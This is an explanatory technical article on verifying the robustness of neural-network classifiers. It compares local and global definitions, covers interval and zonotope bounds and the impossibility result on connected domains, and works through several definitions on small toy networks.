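# Global robustness verification of neural networks over the entire input domain

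## What does it mean for a neural network to be robust at one input?

Robustness verification is a branch of formal methods that aims to prove that small changes to a neural network's input cannot change its output, or can change it only slightly. Much of the motivation comes from adversarial examples in image classification, where an attacker changes the pixels of a correctly classified image by amounts too small for a person to notice and the network assigns it a different class. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worried about adversarial examples in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* because engineers had begun to use neural networks as controllers in cars and aircraft. Testing can find adversarial examples but cannot show that none exist, since even a tiny neighbourhood of one image contains far more inputs than anyone could try. A verifier is a program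 that reasons about the whole neighbourhood at once.

### The classifier and its scores

A feed-forward network computes in layers, with no loops. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. In a classifier, the last layer outputs one score per class. For a network f and an input x, the predicted class, written class(f(x)), is the class with the highest score.

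Many classifiers then apply the softmax function, which converts the scores s₁, s₂, … into positive numbers that sum to 1. Class i receives exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). The largest of these numbers is called the network's confidence. It depends only on the differences between scores, so it need not match how often the network is right.

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use a running example small enough to compute by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, two ReLU neurons and one output:

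z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  output = z₁ + z₂

The network needs a second output to choose between two classes, so we add one that always equals 1.25. The network then predicts "high" when z₁ + z₂ is greater than 1.25 and "low" when it is less. At the input (0.8, 0.3), the neurons produce 1.1 and 0.5, which sum to 1.6, so the network predicts "high" with about 59% confidence. At (0.5, 0.5), they produce 1 and 0, so it predicts "low" with about 56% confidence.

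### Distance and the definition

The size of a change is measured with a norm, so a robustness radius means little unless the norm is known. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single coordinate, while the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. Moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.6) covers 0.1 in ℓ∞ and about 0.14 in ℓ2. The two can differ much more when there are more coordinates. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers, and shifting every one of them by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 in ℓ∞ but about 5.5 in ℓ2.

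The ε-ball around an input is the set of all inputs within distance ε of it. It is round under the ℓ2 norm and a box under the ℓ∞ norm. Most verification work uses the box, partly because layer-by-layer arithmetic can directly use its lower and upper limits on each coordinate. For images, authors usually write ε as a fraction of 255, the usual maximum for a colour value, so ε = 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8 steps.

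A network f is locally robust at an input x₀ with radius ε when

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖ ≤ ε:  class(f(x′)) = class(f(x₀))

A proof of this statement for one x₀ and one ε is called a certificate. The definition doesn't involve the correct label, so a network that labels every image "cat" is locally robust at every image, for any radius. Robustness is therefore useful only alongside accuracy, and the usual summary statistic, certified accuracy, combines the two.

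### Bounding the output over a small box

For the toy network at (0.8, 0.3) with ε = 0.1 in ℓ∞, the box contains every input with x₁ between 0.7 and 0.9 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. To certify the prediction "high", a verifier has to show that the score stays above 1.25 throughout the box.

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, passes a lower and an upper limit through the network one layer at a time. Here x₁ + x₂ lies in [0.9, 1.3] and x₁ − x₂ in [0.3, 0.7]. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing, and adding the limits puts the score in [1.2, 2.0]. The lower limit of 1.2 is below the cut-off, so the method cannot certify robustness. But no input in the box has a score of 1.2, because the smallest z₁ requires x₂ = 0.2 and the smallest z₂ requires x₂ = 0.4. Interval arithmetic adds the two minimums as though both could occur at the same input.

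A zonotope avoids this mistake. The verifier stores this set of points as a centre plus a list of directions of movement, so later layers still depend explicitly on the original inputs. In this box the score is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁. The x₂ terms cancel, so the score lies in [1.4, 1.8] and the verifier can certify robustness.

The example was easy because both ReLUs were stable. A ReLU is stable over a region when its input keeps one sign there, so it acts as a linear function that either copies its input or outputs 0. If we move the box to (0.5, 0.5) and keep ε = 0.1, the first neuron remains stable because its input stays between 0.8 and 1.2. The second neuron's input, x₁ − x₂, now ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, so its ReLU is unstable and no single linear formula describes it over the box.

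One way to proceed is to approximate the ReLU function by a straight band that contains it. Here z₂ always lies between ½(x₁ − x₂) and ½(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1. The score is then at most 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.1, which reaches 1.3 at the corner (0.6, 0.6). The network predicts "low" at the centre, so it is robust if the score stays below 1.25 throughout the box, but this bound is too loose to prove that. The other way is to split the box into two cases. Where x₁ ≥ x₂ the score equals 2x₁, and where x₁ ≤ x₂ it equals x₁ + x₂. Neither exceeds 1.2 in the box, so the network is robust there.

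Splitting gives the exact answer, but a network with n unstable ReLUs can require solving 2ⁿ linear problems in the worst case, as Katz and colleagues point out. Small input regions help because more ReLUs stay stable. Over the entire unit square, the second neuron's input in the toy network ranges from −1 to 1, so its ReLU is unstable. The zonotope calculation by Athavale and colleagues bounds the output by 3 over this region, although the true maximum is 2.

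A verifier can also approximate the largest radius it can certify by running repeatedly with different values of ε. For the toy network at (0.5, 0.5), the limit is 0.125, because at x₁ = 0.625 the score reaches 1.25 and the input lies on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never declares a network robust when an adversarial example exists in the ball. It is complete if it always reaches a verdict, given enough time. Interval arithmetic and zonotopes, used alone, are sound but incomplete: a bound of 1.3 against a cut-off of 1.25 can't settle whether the network is robust. Splitting every unstable ReLU makes a method complete. Current tools mostly combine approximation and splitting through branch and bound, which tries the faster approximation first and splits only the cases that remain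 undecided.

A complete verifier will always reach an answer given enough time, but in practice it often times out. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) presents an incomplete verifier that uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear within each region where the same neurons are active. The algorithm starts in the region containing x₀, measures the distance to nearby region borders and decision boundaries, and visits every neighbouring region that might intersect the ball. It returns "robust", "not robust" with a concrete adversarial example, or "unknown". The paper compares it with a complete method based on mixed-integer programming, a general technique for optimisation with yes-or-no variables, on a small handwritten-digit classifier with three layers of 20 neurons. Over 100 test images, with ε = 0.25 in ℓ2 and a limit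 of 120 seconds per image, the incomplete verifier returned "unknown" on four and timed out on one, while the complete method timed out on 33. The median time was 0.012 seconds for the incomplete verifier and 97 seconds for the complete method.

A verifier can also be unsound in practice even if its algorithm is sound on paper. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on the field's annual contest, where a correct verdict earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Eight of the thirteen tools had at least one entry in the organisers' tally of incorrect results, which includes missing counterexamples. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Rounding can cause errors because the proofs usually assume exact real numbers, while the networks run in finite precision. Bugs can also cause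 them, and the contest now includes benchmarks with answers known in advance to expose false proofs. A certificate from a single tool is strong evidence, but somewhat weaker than an independently checked theorem.

### What standard practice certifies

Researchers summarise local robustness over a test set, a collection of labelled examples that the network did not see in training. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier certifies as robust at a stated radius. In the comparison by Fromherz and colleagues, the verifier proved the network robust on 87 of the 100 digit images, but the network misclassified five of those, so its certified accuracy was 82%.

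Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report some of the best current figures for ReLU networks. They train each network with a loss that includes interval bounds, to make it easier to verify, and then check it with the verifier α,β-CROWN. They also report accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks.

| Test images | ε (ℓ∞) | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
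|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet (photographs, 200 classes) | 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might succeed where AutoAttack failed, and certified accuracy is a lower bound, since a stronger verifier might prove more. The two are close for these networks, but they can be far apart for others. Melis and colleagues also tested networks trained on adversarial examples without regard to verification. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, such a network kept 72.41% accuracy under attack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The network may well be robust at many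 of those images, but nobody has proved it. Ten images is a small sample, though the same thing happened on all five benchmarks.

Certified accuracy thus depends partly on the verifier. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark whose proposer trained two CIFAR-10 networks for ε = 2/255 and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. The narrower network had 83.54% standard accuracy and 66.04% certified accuracy, with 6.58% of the images unresolved after 1,000 seconds. The wider network had higher standard accuracy, 85.37%, but lower certified accuracy, 60.28%, with 14.33% unresolved. If the same fraction of unresolved images were robust for both networks, the wider network would be robust on more images once that fraction exceeded about 74%.

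All these figures concern balls around chosen data points. Several of the contest's benchmarks similarly take images from a test set and use a box around each as the input region. According to its developers, another benchmark, a set of safety certificates for control systems, covers the entire state space, while most others cover small neighbourhoods of data samples or only part of the space. The networks in this benchmark have two to six inputs.

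### One run or two

Certifying every input changes the logical form of the question as well as enlarging the region. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) explains the difference in terms of runs, where a run is one execution of the network on one input. Local robustness is a safety property, which a single bad run can refute. The centre x₀ and its class are known beforehand, so one perturbed input with a different class is enough. Global robustness is a two-safety property, which can only be refuted by comparing two runs. In the toy network, the input (0.62, 0.5) scores 1.24 and is classified as "low", while (0.63, 0.5) scores 1.26 and is classified as "high". Neither result is a violation alone, but the pair may be. Verifiers can handle such properties by analysing two copies of the network together, but the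 standard tools are only beginning to support this. Until 2026 the contest's specification language could not express a property that applies the same network more than once.

Katz and colleagues recognized early that a local robustness certificate at one point need not carry over to unchecked points, and that someone has to decide what radius is acceptable for each point. A deployed network will receive inputs that were in no test set, so a guarantee should ideally cover those too. Requiring local robustness at every x₀ would do this, but the pair at 0.62 and 0.63 violates this requirement for any ε of 0.01 or more.

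## Can a classifier be robust at every input?

Requiring local robustness at every x₀, with the same ε throughout, amounts to a single condition on pairs of inputs. A network f with input domain D is globally robust in this sense, with radius ε > 0, when

for every x and y in D with ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε:  class(f(x)) = class(f(y))

Athavale and colleagues call this the "naive lifting" of the local property. The toy network fails it at the pair with x₁ = 0.62 and 0.63. Better weights would not help, because if the domain is a single connected piece, a network can satisfy the naive definition only by giving every input the same class, however small ε is.

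### Why only a constant classifier passes

A network that satisfies the naive definition for some ε must be constant if the straight line between any two inputs lies inside D, as it does when D is a box. Take any two inputs p and q, and mark finitely many points along the line between them, starting at p and ending at q, so that each is within ε of the next. By the definition, neighbouring points have the same class, so p and q do too.

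The same chain contains a violation in any network that uses two classes. In the toy network, (0.5, 0.5) is "low" and (0.8, 0.3) is "high". With ε = 0.1 in ℓ∞, three equal steps lead from the first point to the second, and the score rises from 1.0 to 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6. The cut-off is 1.25, so the class changes in the middle step, between roughly (0.6, 0.43) and (0.7, 0.37).

The proof needs a positive ε, exactly one class per input, and a chain of inputs in D from p to q with no step longer than ε. It doesn't need ReLUs or continuous scores, so it also covers decision trees, which jump from one class to another at a threshold. The inputs in the chain don't have to lie on a straight line. A domain is connected if it cannot be divided into two non-empty parts such that every point in each part is a positive distance from the other part. In a connected domain, chains from p reach every input.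 Otherwise, every input they reach would be more than ε from every input they miss, and the domain would divide into two such parts.

On a connected domain, a classifier still can't be robust at every input if the radius is allowed to vary, so that each input has its own ball, however small. Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026) define robustness at a point this way in *Robust Classification in ML*, requiring the classification to hold throughout some open neighbourhood of the point. To see why this fails, take a line from an input of class a to an input of another class, look at the midpoint, and keep whichever half still has class a at one end and a different class at the other. Repeating this forever narrows the line down to one point z, and every ball around z contains inputs of class a and inputs of other classes. So z has no robustness radius. It lies on the decision boundary, which *On the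 Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) similarly defines as the inputs where an arbitrarily small change can switch the class.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) prove in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that if a network is locally robust with radius ε at two inputs and gives them different classes, the inputs are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise their midpoint would lie within ε of both and would have to be assigned both classes. A band of inputs without ε-robustness therefore separates the robust regions of any two classes. This band can be small. For the toy network with ε = 0.01 in ℓ∞, it covers about 3% of the unit square, and the network is robust on the rest.

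### Does it follow that nothing can be certified?

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, draw much stronger conclusions from this argument. They consider non-trivial classifiers (those that use at least two classes) on real-valued features. They claim that no such classifier is globally robust for any ε, that each one has an input where it is not locally robust for any ε, and that robustness cannot be certified.

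Their main example has a single input feature. They train a linear classifier on five points, with class 0 at 0, 0.3 and 0.4 and class 1 at 0.7 and 1. The classifier predicts class 1 for inputs from about 0.6946 upwards. It is locally robust at 0.7 for every ε below about 0.0054, but at the threshold itself it is not robust for any ε.

The claim about global robustness and the existence of an input with no robustness radius both follow from the naive definition if the feature space has no gaps. The published proof covers only two classes and relies on the existence of a switching point without constructing one. The halving argument fills in that step, and comparing class a with all the other classes together extends the proof to more than two classes.

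The claim about certification depends on how certification is defined. Izza and Marques-Silva use a definition from earlier work, under which a classifier is certifiably robust if it is easy to guarantee, for any input, a constant prediction in "some set around" that input. No method can do this at the boundary point z, so no method can certify every input. But the definition doesn't fix a radius. If the certified set may shrink as the input approaches the boundary, only inputs on the boundary itself can't be certified, and in the one-feature example that is a single number. With a fixed ε, the exceptions form an interval of width 2ε around that number. In both cases, the proof doesn't rule out certificates for inputs farther away.

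Izza and Marques-Silva nevertheless write that "any classifier declared local robust is guaranteed not to be so", and they give the annual verification contest as a leading example. This doesn't follow, because their own definition of local robustness applies to one input, and a typical robustness verdict in the contest concerns one image and one radius. The toy network is robust at (0.8, 0.3) with ε = 0.1 regardless of how it behaves at x₁ = 0.625. The verdict becomes false only if "locally robust" is taken to mean robust at every input instead of at this one.

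The constructive half of their paper relies on the narrower meaning, because it recommends robustness tools for explaining predictions. An algorithm holds some features of an input fixed, uses the tool to check whether an adversarial example remains within ε, and discards features as long as none does. The remaining features are enough to guarantee the prediction within ε of that input. If the tools were always wrong when they found no adversarial example near a single input, these explanations would be wrong too.

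Their complaint is stronger when it concerns what people infer from a test set. *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021) uses a small decision tree to show that the share of robust test points can differ greatly between two test sets whose points lie close together. It describes how a classifier might score 0.7 on one set and 0.4 on the other, though both represent the same data distribution. One reply is that the test points come from the distribution of inputs the network will meet. Izza and Marques-Silva answer that a distribution makes some inputs unlikely without excluding them, and that verifiers based on exact reasoning ignore likelihood inside the ball anyway, so it is odd to invoke it when choosing the centres. The first point is correct, and it limits what any sampled figure can show. The second is weaker, because the test images used as centres represent what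 the network will ordinarily receive, while the ball around each one represents what an attacker or a faulty sensor might do to it.

### Domains with gaps

A gap wider than ε breaks the chain. Suppose the inputs to the one-feature classifier could only lie in [0, 0.4] or [0.7, 1], the ranges that its training data span. Inputs of different classes would then be at least 0.3 apart, and the classifier would satisfy the naive definition for every ε below 0.3 without moving its threshold from 0.6946. The chain can still cross a gap narrower than ε. For example, if we remove only the threshold from the number line, the naive definition still fails for every ε, even though every remaining input has some robustness radius of its own.

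Categorical features, which take one of a few separate values, naturally create gaps in the input space. Athavale et al. (2024) discuss two fairness verifiers that divide the space by categorical values and compare only inputs with the same values. The impossibility proof then applies within each part, so a network passes only if the categorical values alone determine the class. Athavale et al. consider this too restrictive for robustness, where continuous inputs normally need to be able to change the class.

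One could also restrict the domain to a list of inputs, but Izza and Marques-Silva object that nobody would need a classifier if the inputs were known in advance. A monitor avoids this objection by checking inputs as they arrive, but it gives a weaker guarantee. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) proves that a globally robust classifier passes this check on every sequence of inputs, while a classifier that passes on one sequence need not be globally robust. Changing its answers at two nearby inputs outside the sequence can break global robustness without affecting the check.

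Whether a classifier can be robust at every input also depends on which perturbations are allowed. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) states that robustness at every input is impossible for any non-trivial classifier and any non-trivial perturbation. That is right for norm balls on a connected domain, but too broad if a perturbation can change only part of the input. For example, a classifier that uses only the right half of an image can output two classes, yet perturbing the left half never changes its answer.

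### Discrete inputs

Digital images store colours in whole steps of the 0–255 scale. If ε is smaller than one step, the only image within ε of x is x itself, so every classifier satisfies the naive definition. If ε is at least one step, the chain argument applies again. Under ℓ∞ all the values can change at once, so at most 255 steps connect any two images of the same size. Izza and Marques-Silva also put the threshold at the size of the discretisation step.

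Their claim that some input has no robustness radius fails here, since a radius of half a step works for every image. If the decision boundary is defined by arbitrarily small changes, it is empty on such a grid, even though the class changes between neighbouring images. The chain argument still applies because it needs only steps of length ε. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) uses a similar argument for strings of bits. If two functions agree on one string and disagree on another, then there is a string on which they agree until a single bit is flipped. The paper uses this to bound what a learner can achieve from a limited number of examples.

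Izza and Marques-Silva also ran an experiment on discrete inputs, using eight MNIST and five CIFAR-10 binarized neural networks, whose neurons output only two values. They encoded two copies of each network and used a solver to search for two inputs that the network classifies differently, first within an ℓ0 distance of 1, where at most one feature differs, and then within an ℓ∞ distance of one discretisation step. The solver found a pair in all 26 searches, taking less than six seconds in 22 of them and 158 seconds in the slowest.

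This outcome was certain in advance. An MNIST image has 784 features, so a chain of at most 784 single-feature changes connects any two images. If the network assigns them different classes, the class must change somewhere along the chain. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a well-trained network from a bad one. The solver could also return any input, so the pairs it found did not have to look like digits.

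### A strip of exact ties

The proof assumed that every input has exactly one class. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, constructs a function that escapes the impossibility by giving up this premise. It takes one number x and returns two scores. The first score f₁ is 0 up to x = −1, rises to ½ at x = −½, stays at ½ until x = ½, rises to 1 at x = 1, and stays there. The second is f₂ = 1 − f₁. Four ReLUs are enough to compute it:

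f₁(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + ½) + ReLU(x − ½) − ReLU(x − 1)

Class 2 wins below −½ and class 1 wins above ½. Between these points the scores are equal, and Wurm allows either class as the answer. Inputs with clearly different classes are therefore more than 1 apart, so any two inputs within distance 1 share an admissible class, and Wurm gives the robustness radius as 1. His formal definition, however, requires a single class to be admissible throughout a ball. Under that definition the radius is ½, because a larger ball around 0 contains inputs that clearly belong to each class. The two criteria give the same radius when every input has only one admissible class.

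A program that must output one class has to break ties, and any rule for breaking them again makes it impossible to be robust at every input. For example, if ties go to class 1, the class changes at −½. A program that reports the tie instead is abstaining on that input.

Wurm calls such functions "very artificial" and thinks they are unlikely to arise in a network of "natural origin", because the usual training methods do not produce areas of equal classification. He offers no experiment, but the geometry of ReLU networks supports his view. Two scores can tie throughout a strip only if their difference is constant and equal to 0 on one of the network's linear regions. There are finitely many regions, so only finitely many values of the final bias allow such a tie. In Wurm's function, adding any small positive number to f₁ puts the whole strip in class 1.

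*On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* (2020) contains a matching result for networks with one output. For all but certain exceptional cut-offs, the inputs that score exactly the cut-off form only the boundary between the regions above and below it. A network without biases in its final layer can still have exact ties over a region, because every score is 0 wherever all the neurons in the last hidden layer are inactive. But the classifier would satisfy the naive definition only if such regions separated the classes everywhere and were at least ε wide.

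### Ways out

Researchers avoid the impossibility in four ways. Some limit how much the scores may change instead of requiring the class to stay the same. Leino and colleagues let the classifier abstain, and Athavale and colleagues ignore predictions made with low confidence. Others restrict the guarantee to certain inputs.

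## Which definitions of global robustness can a network satisfy?

*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) expresses several definitions of global robustness in one notation, as conditions on pairs of inputs and their outputs. Every definition in this section takes that form.

The 2026 paper by Athavale and colleagues contains a classifier simple enough to test all of these definitions by hand. Its input is one real number x. The class "plus" has score x and the class "minus" has score 0, so the classifier predicts plus when x ≥ 0 and minus otherwise. Softmax gives the predicted class a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−|x|)), which is 50% at the boundary and approaches 100% as |x| grows. For any threshold τ of at least 0.5, the confidence exceeds τ when |x| > ln(τ/(1 − τ)). For τ = 0.75, this means |x| > ln 3, or about 1.10.

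### Limiting how much the scores change

Katz and colleagues proposed the earliest of these definitions in 2017. A network f is (ε, δ)-globally robust on a domain D when

for every x and y in D with ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε, and every class i:  |fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(y)| ≤ δ

where fᵢ is the score of class i. (Their paper swaps the two letters and uses a strict inequality.) They had two reasons for it. A single pair (ε, δ) covers the whole domain, so nobody has to choose a radius for each point. Inputs on the border also stop counting as failures, since their neighbours need only similar scores.

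In the example, the first score changes by as much as the input does and the second never changes, so the definition holds exactly when δ ≥ ε. If f returned softmax probabilities instead of raw scores, an input change of 1.5 would change a probability by at most 0.36, which happens when x goes from −0.75 to 0.75. A value of δ therefore means little unless we know whether it bounds scores or probabilities.

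A global Lipschitz bound covers every ε at once. A network has Lipschitz constant K or less when

for every x and y in D, and every class i:  |fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(y)| ≤ K‖x − y‖

The example satisfies this for K = 1 and for no smaller K. Every ReLU network has some finite K, so only the size of K matters.

For classification, bounding the difference between two scores is more useful, because the class changes when one score overtakes another. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) uses a constant Lᵢⱼ that limits how fast the gap between the scores of classes i and j can change. If the winning class j leads every other class i by more than ε·Lᵢⱼ, then every input within ε has the same class. In the example the constant is 1, so the test certifies the prediction when |x| > ε. The test is almost exact here, but in larger networks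 the constant is usually an overestimate.

### Abstaining near the boundary

Leino and colleagues add an output ⊥, by which the classifier declines to answer. Their definition is

for every x and y in D with ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε:  F(x) = F(y), or F(x) = ⊥, or F(y) = ⊥

where F(x) is the class or ⊥. They wanted a definition that matches what a system does when it certifies each input on arrival and refuses those it cannot certify. *Position* (2025) uses the same relation to distinguish methods based on global Lipschitz constants from those that certify one point at a time.

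The example classifier never abstains, so it fails this definition for every ε. Suppose instead that it abstains on inputs from −a to a. Any two inputs with different answers are then more than 2a apart, so the definition holds exactly when ε ≤ 2a. For ε = 1.5, abstaining on inputs from −0.75 to 0.75 is enough.

Leino and colleagues place the abstaining region by giving ⊥ its own score, which is the highest score that any rival class could reach, relative to the winner, within a chosen radius r. In the example, this makes the classifier abstain whenever |x| ≤ r. They prove that r = ε/2 is enough for ε-global robustness. For ε = 1.5, this gives r = 0.75, and the classifier answers "plus" at 0.8 but abstains at −0.7, where the original classifier would answer "minus". An answer therefore certifies the original classifier only within r, half the global ε. To certify it within 1.5, we need r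 = 1.5, and then inputs with different answers are more than 3 apart.

Calzavara and colleagues object that this definition cannot be used to assess an existing classifier that has no ⊥ output. They propose finding a region where the classifier is provably stable and making it abstain everywhere else.

### Ignoring low-confidence predictions

The 2024 paper by Athavale and colleagues applies to ordinary classifiers. It relies on the idea that a good network has low confidence near its decision boundaries, and it exempts pairs of inputs that both have low confidence. A network satisfies asymmetric confidence-based robustness when

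for every x and y in D with ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε and conf(f(x)) > τ:  class(f(x)) = class(f(y))

Here conf is the softmax confidence. Every input with confidence above the threshold must be locally robust with radius ε, but the neighbour y can have any confidence. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) adapts this form to discretised inputs. There, ε becomes a whole number of steps for each numerical feature, and categorical features must match.

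In the example, an input just above ln(τ/(1 − τ)) must remain "plus" after a step of ε towards 0. The definition therefore holds exactly when ε ≤ ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is about 1.10 at τ = 0.75. It fails at ε = 1.5 because the input 1.1 is "plus" with confidence just above 75%, and −0.4, which is 1.5 away, is "minus" with confidence 60%.

In 2026 Athavale and colleagues argued that this is too strict for systems that reject low-confidence answers. They imagine a photograph of a dog that a network labels "dog" with 95% confidence, and a slightly altered copy that it labels "cat" with 60%. If the system discards anything below 80%, the second label does no harm. Their symmetric form therefore requires both inputs to be above the threshold:

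for every x and y in D with ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε, conf(f(x)) > τ and conf(f(y)) > τ:  class(f(x)) = class(f(y))

In the example, confident "plus" and confident "minus" inputs are more than 2 ln(τ/(1 − τ)) apart, so the symmetric form holds exactly when ε is at most this value. At τ = 0.75 the limit is about 2.20, so the symmetric form holds with ε = 1.5, but the asymmetric form fails.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, measure confidence differently and turn the threshold into the result. They use the margin, which is the score of a class minus the highest score of any other class. For a class c and a margin m, their property is

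for every x and y in D with ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε and a margin of at least m for c at x:  class(f(y)) = c

The minimal globally robust bound is the smallest m for which this holds. It is how confident the network must be before its answer is safe, so users don't have to guess a threshold in advance. The definition also allows other perturbations in place of the ε-ball, such as a change in brightness or a black square over part of the image. A targeted variant rules out only certain mistakes, for example a change in classification from dog to truck but not from dog to cat.

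In the example, the bound is ε. An input can cross the boundary in one step if its margin is below ε, but not if it is above ε. Strictly speaking, ε is the lower limit of the margins that work, because an input with margin exactly ε can land on the tie at 0.

| Definition | When the example satisfies it | For ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (ε, δ)-global robustness | δ ≥ ε | δ of at least 1.5 |
| Lipschitz bound | K ≥ 1 | the same for every ε |
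| Abstain label, abstaining from −a to a | ε ≤ 2a | a of at least 0.75 |
| Asymmetric confidence | ε ≤ ln(τ/(1 − τ)) | τ of at least about 0.818 |
| Symmetric confidence | ε ≤ 2 ln(τ/(1 − τ)) | τ of at least about 0.679 |
| Minimal globally robust bound | m > ε | bound of 1.5 |

### Which definition implies which

These definitions form a chain of implications if we allow the parameters to change from one definition to the next. Each row of the table gives one implication and a classifier for which the converse fails.

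| A network with | also satisfies | The reverse fails for |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant K | (ε, Kε)-global robustness for every ε | Scores (s, 0.5), where s rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 0.001 and is flat elsewhere. It is (ε, 1)-globally robust for every ε, but K is 1,000. |
| (ε, δ)-global robustness | a minimal bound of at most 2δ | Scores (x, 0), with the first score rising 1,000 times faster beyond x = 5. For ε = 1.5 the bound is still 1.5, but δ must be 1,500. |
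| a minimal bound of m for every class | asymmetric robustness with τ = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) | Ten classes with scores (x, 0, …, 0). At ε = 3 the asymmetric form holds for τ = 0.75, which matches m = 1.10, but the bound is 3. |
| asymmetric robustness (ε, τ) | symmetric robustness (ε, τ) | Scores (x, 0) with ε = 1.5 and τ = 0.75. |
| symmetric robustness (ε, τ) | the abstain-label definition, if the network abstains whenever its confidence is at most τ | Nothing. For this abstention rule the two are equivalent. |

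The second row holds because a margin shrinks by at most 2δ if no score changes by more than δ. Together, the first two rows imply that any ReLU network satisfies every definition in the chain for some ε > 0, provided that τ is above 0.5. If no score changes faster than K, the asymmetric form holds for every ε up to ln(τ/(1 − τ))/(2K). A network can therefore easily satisfy these definitions for some parameters, but it is harder to determine whether those parameters are useful.

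The third row involves the difference between margin and softmax confidence. With two classes, each determines the other. With more classes, the confidence also depends on the scores below the top two. For ten classes, a margin of ln 3 is compatible with any confidence from 25%, when the other nine classes are tied, to just under 75%, when all but one of them score far below the winner. This gap of 50 percentage points is the largest possible for ten classes, according to the error formula that Athavale and colleagues derived in 2024. The verifier in their 2026 paper avoids the problem by checking a margin of ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which every input with confidence above the threshold τ must have.

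On a box-shaped domain, the fourth implication has a stronger form, in which asymmetric robustness at ε implies symmetric robustness at 2ε. Under asymmetric robustness, every confident input is locally robust with radius ε, so by the midpoint argument of Leino and colleagues, confident inputs with different classes are more than 2ε apart.

The implications can also settle cases that a verifier leaves undecided. Athavale and colleagues tested a network that recognises human activities from 561 sensor inputs. At ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.6, their tool ran out of memory on the asymmetric form but found a counterexample to the symmetric form in about 11 seconds. The same pair of inputs also refutes the asymmetric form. At τ = 0.9, the tool proved the symmetric form and timed out on the asymmetric one. The symmetric form was easier to prove, but the asymmetric form may also be true.

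### Trivial ways to satisfy them

A constant network satisfies every definition here, but a network can also satisfy them trivially while making sensible predictions. Dividing the example's scores by 100 gives (x/100, 0) and leaves every prediction unchanged, but it reduces the δ required for ε = 1.5 from 1.5 to 0.015 and the Lipschitz constant from 1 to 0.01. *LiST* (2026) uses this equivalence in training, where dividing the scores by a temperature has the same effect as dividing the Lipschitz constant by it.

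A small δ or K is therefore not evidence of robustness by itself and has to be compared with the margins on real data. For (ε, δ)-global robustness, a suitable measure is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a margin above 2δ. Each of those inputs is certified at radius ε, so this share is a lower bound on certified accuracy. Dividing all the scores by 100 does not change the share.

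The same division lowers the confidence. If the example's domain runs from −10 to 10, the rescaled classifier's confidence never exceeds 52.5%. At τ = 0.75 both confidence-based forms then hold for every ε, because there are no inputs for them to constrain. Athavale and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that low-confidence networks can be "vacuously safe", but replied that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway and that a separate field deals with it. That is a fair point about building networks, but a reader of a robustness proof still needs to know whether the proof covers any inputs.

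One of their own results may have this problem. They trained a small network on German credit data to classify applicants as good or bad risks. They report that it is robust "for all input distances" once the confidence is at least 0.75, and that counterexamples exist at thresholds below 0.7. If the first claim is literally true and any input has confidence above 0.75, every other input in the domain must have the same class. The counterexamples show that the network uses both classes, so no input can have confidence above 0.75, and the guarantee is empty. This conclusion depends on whether ε = 1.0, the largest distance they ran, spans the full range of the features.

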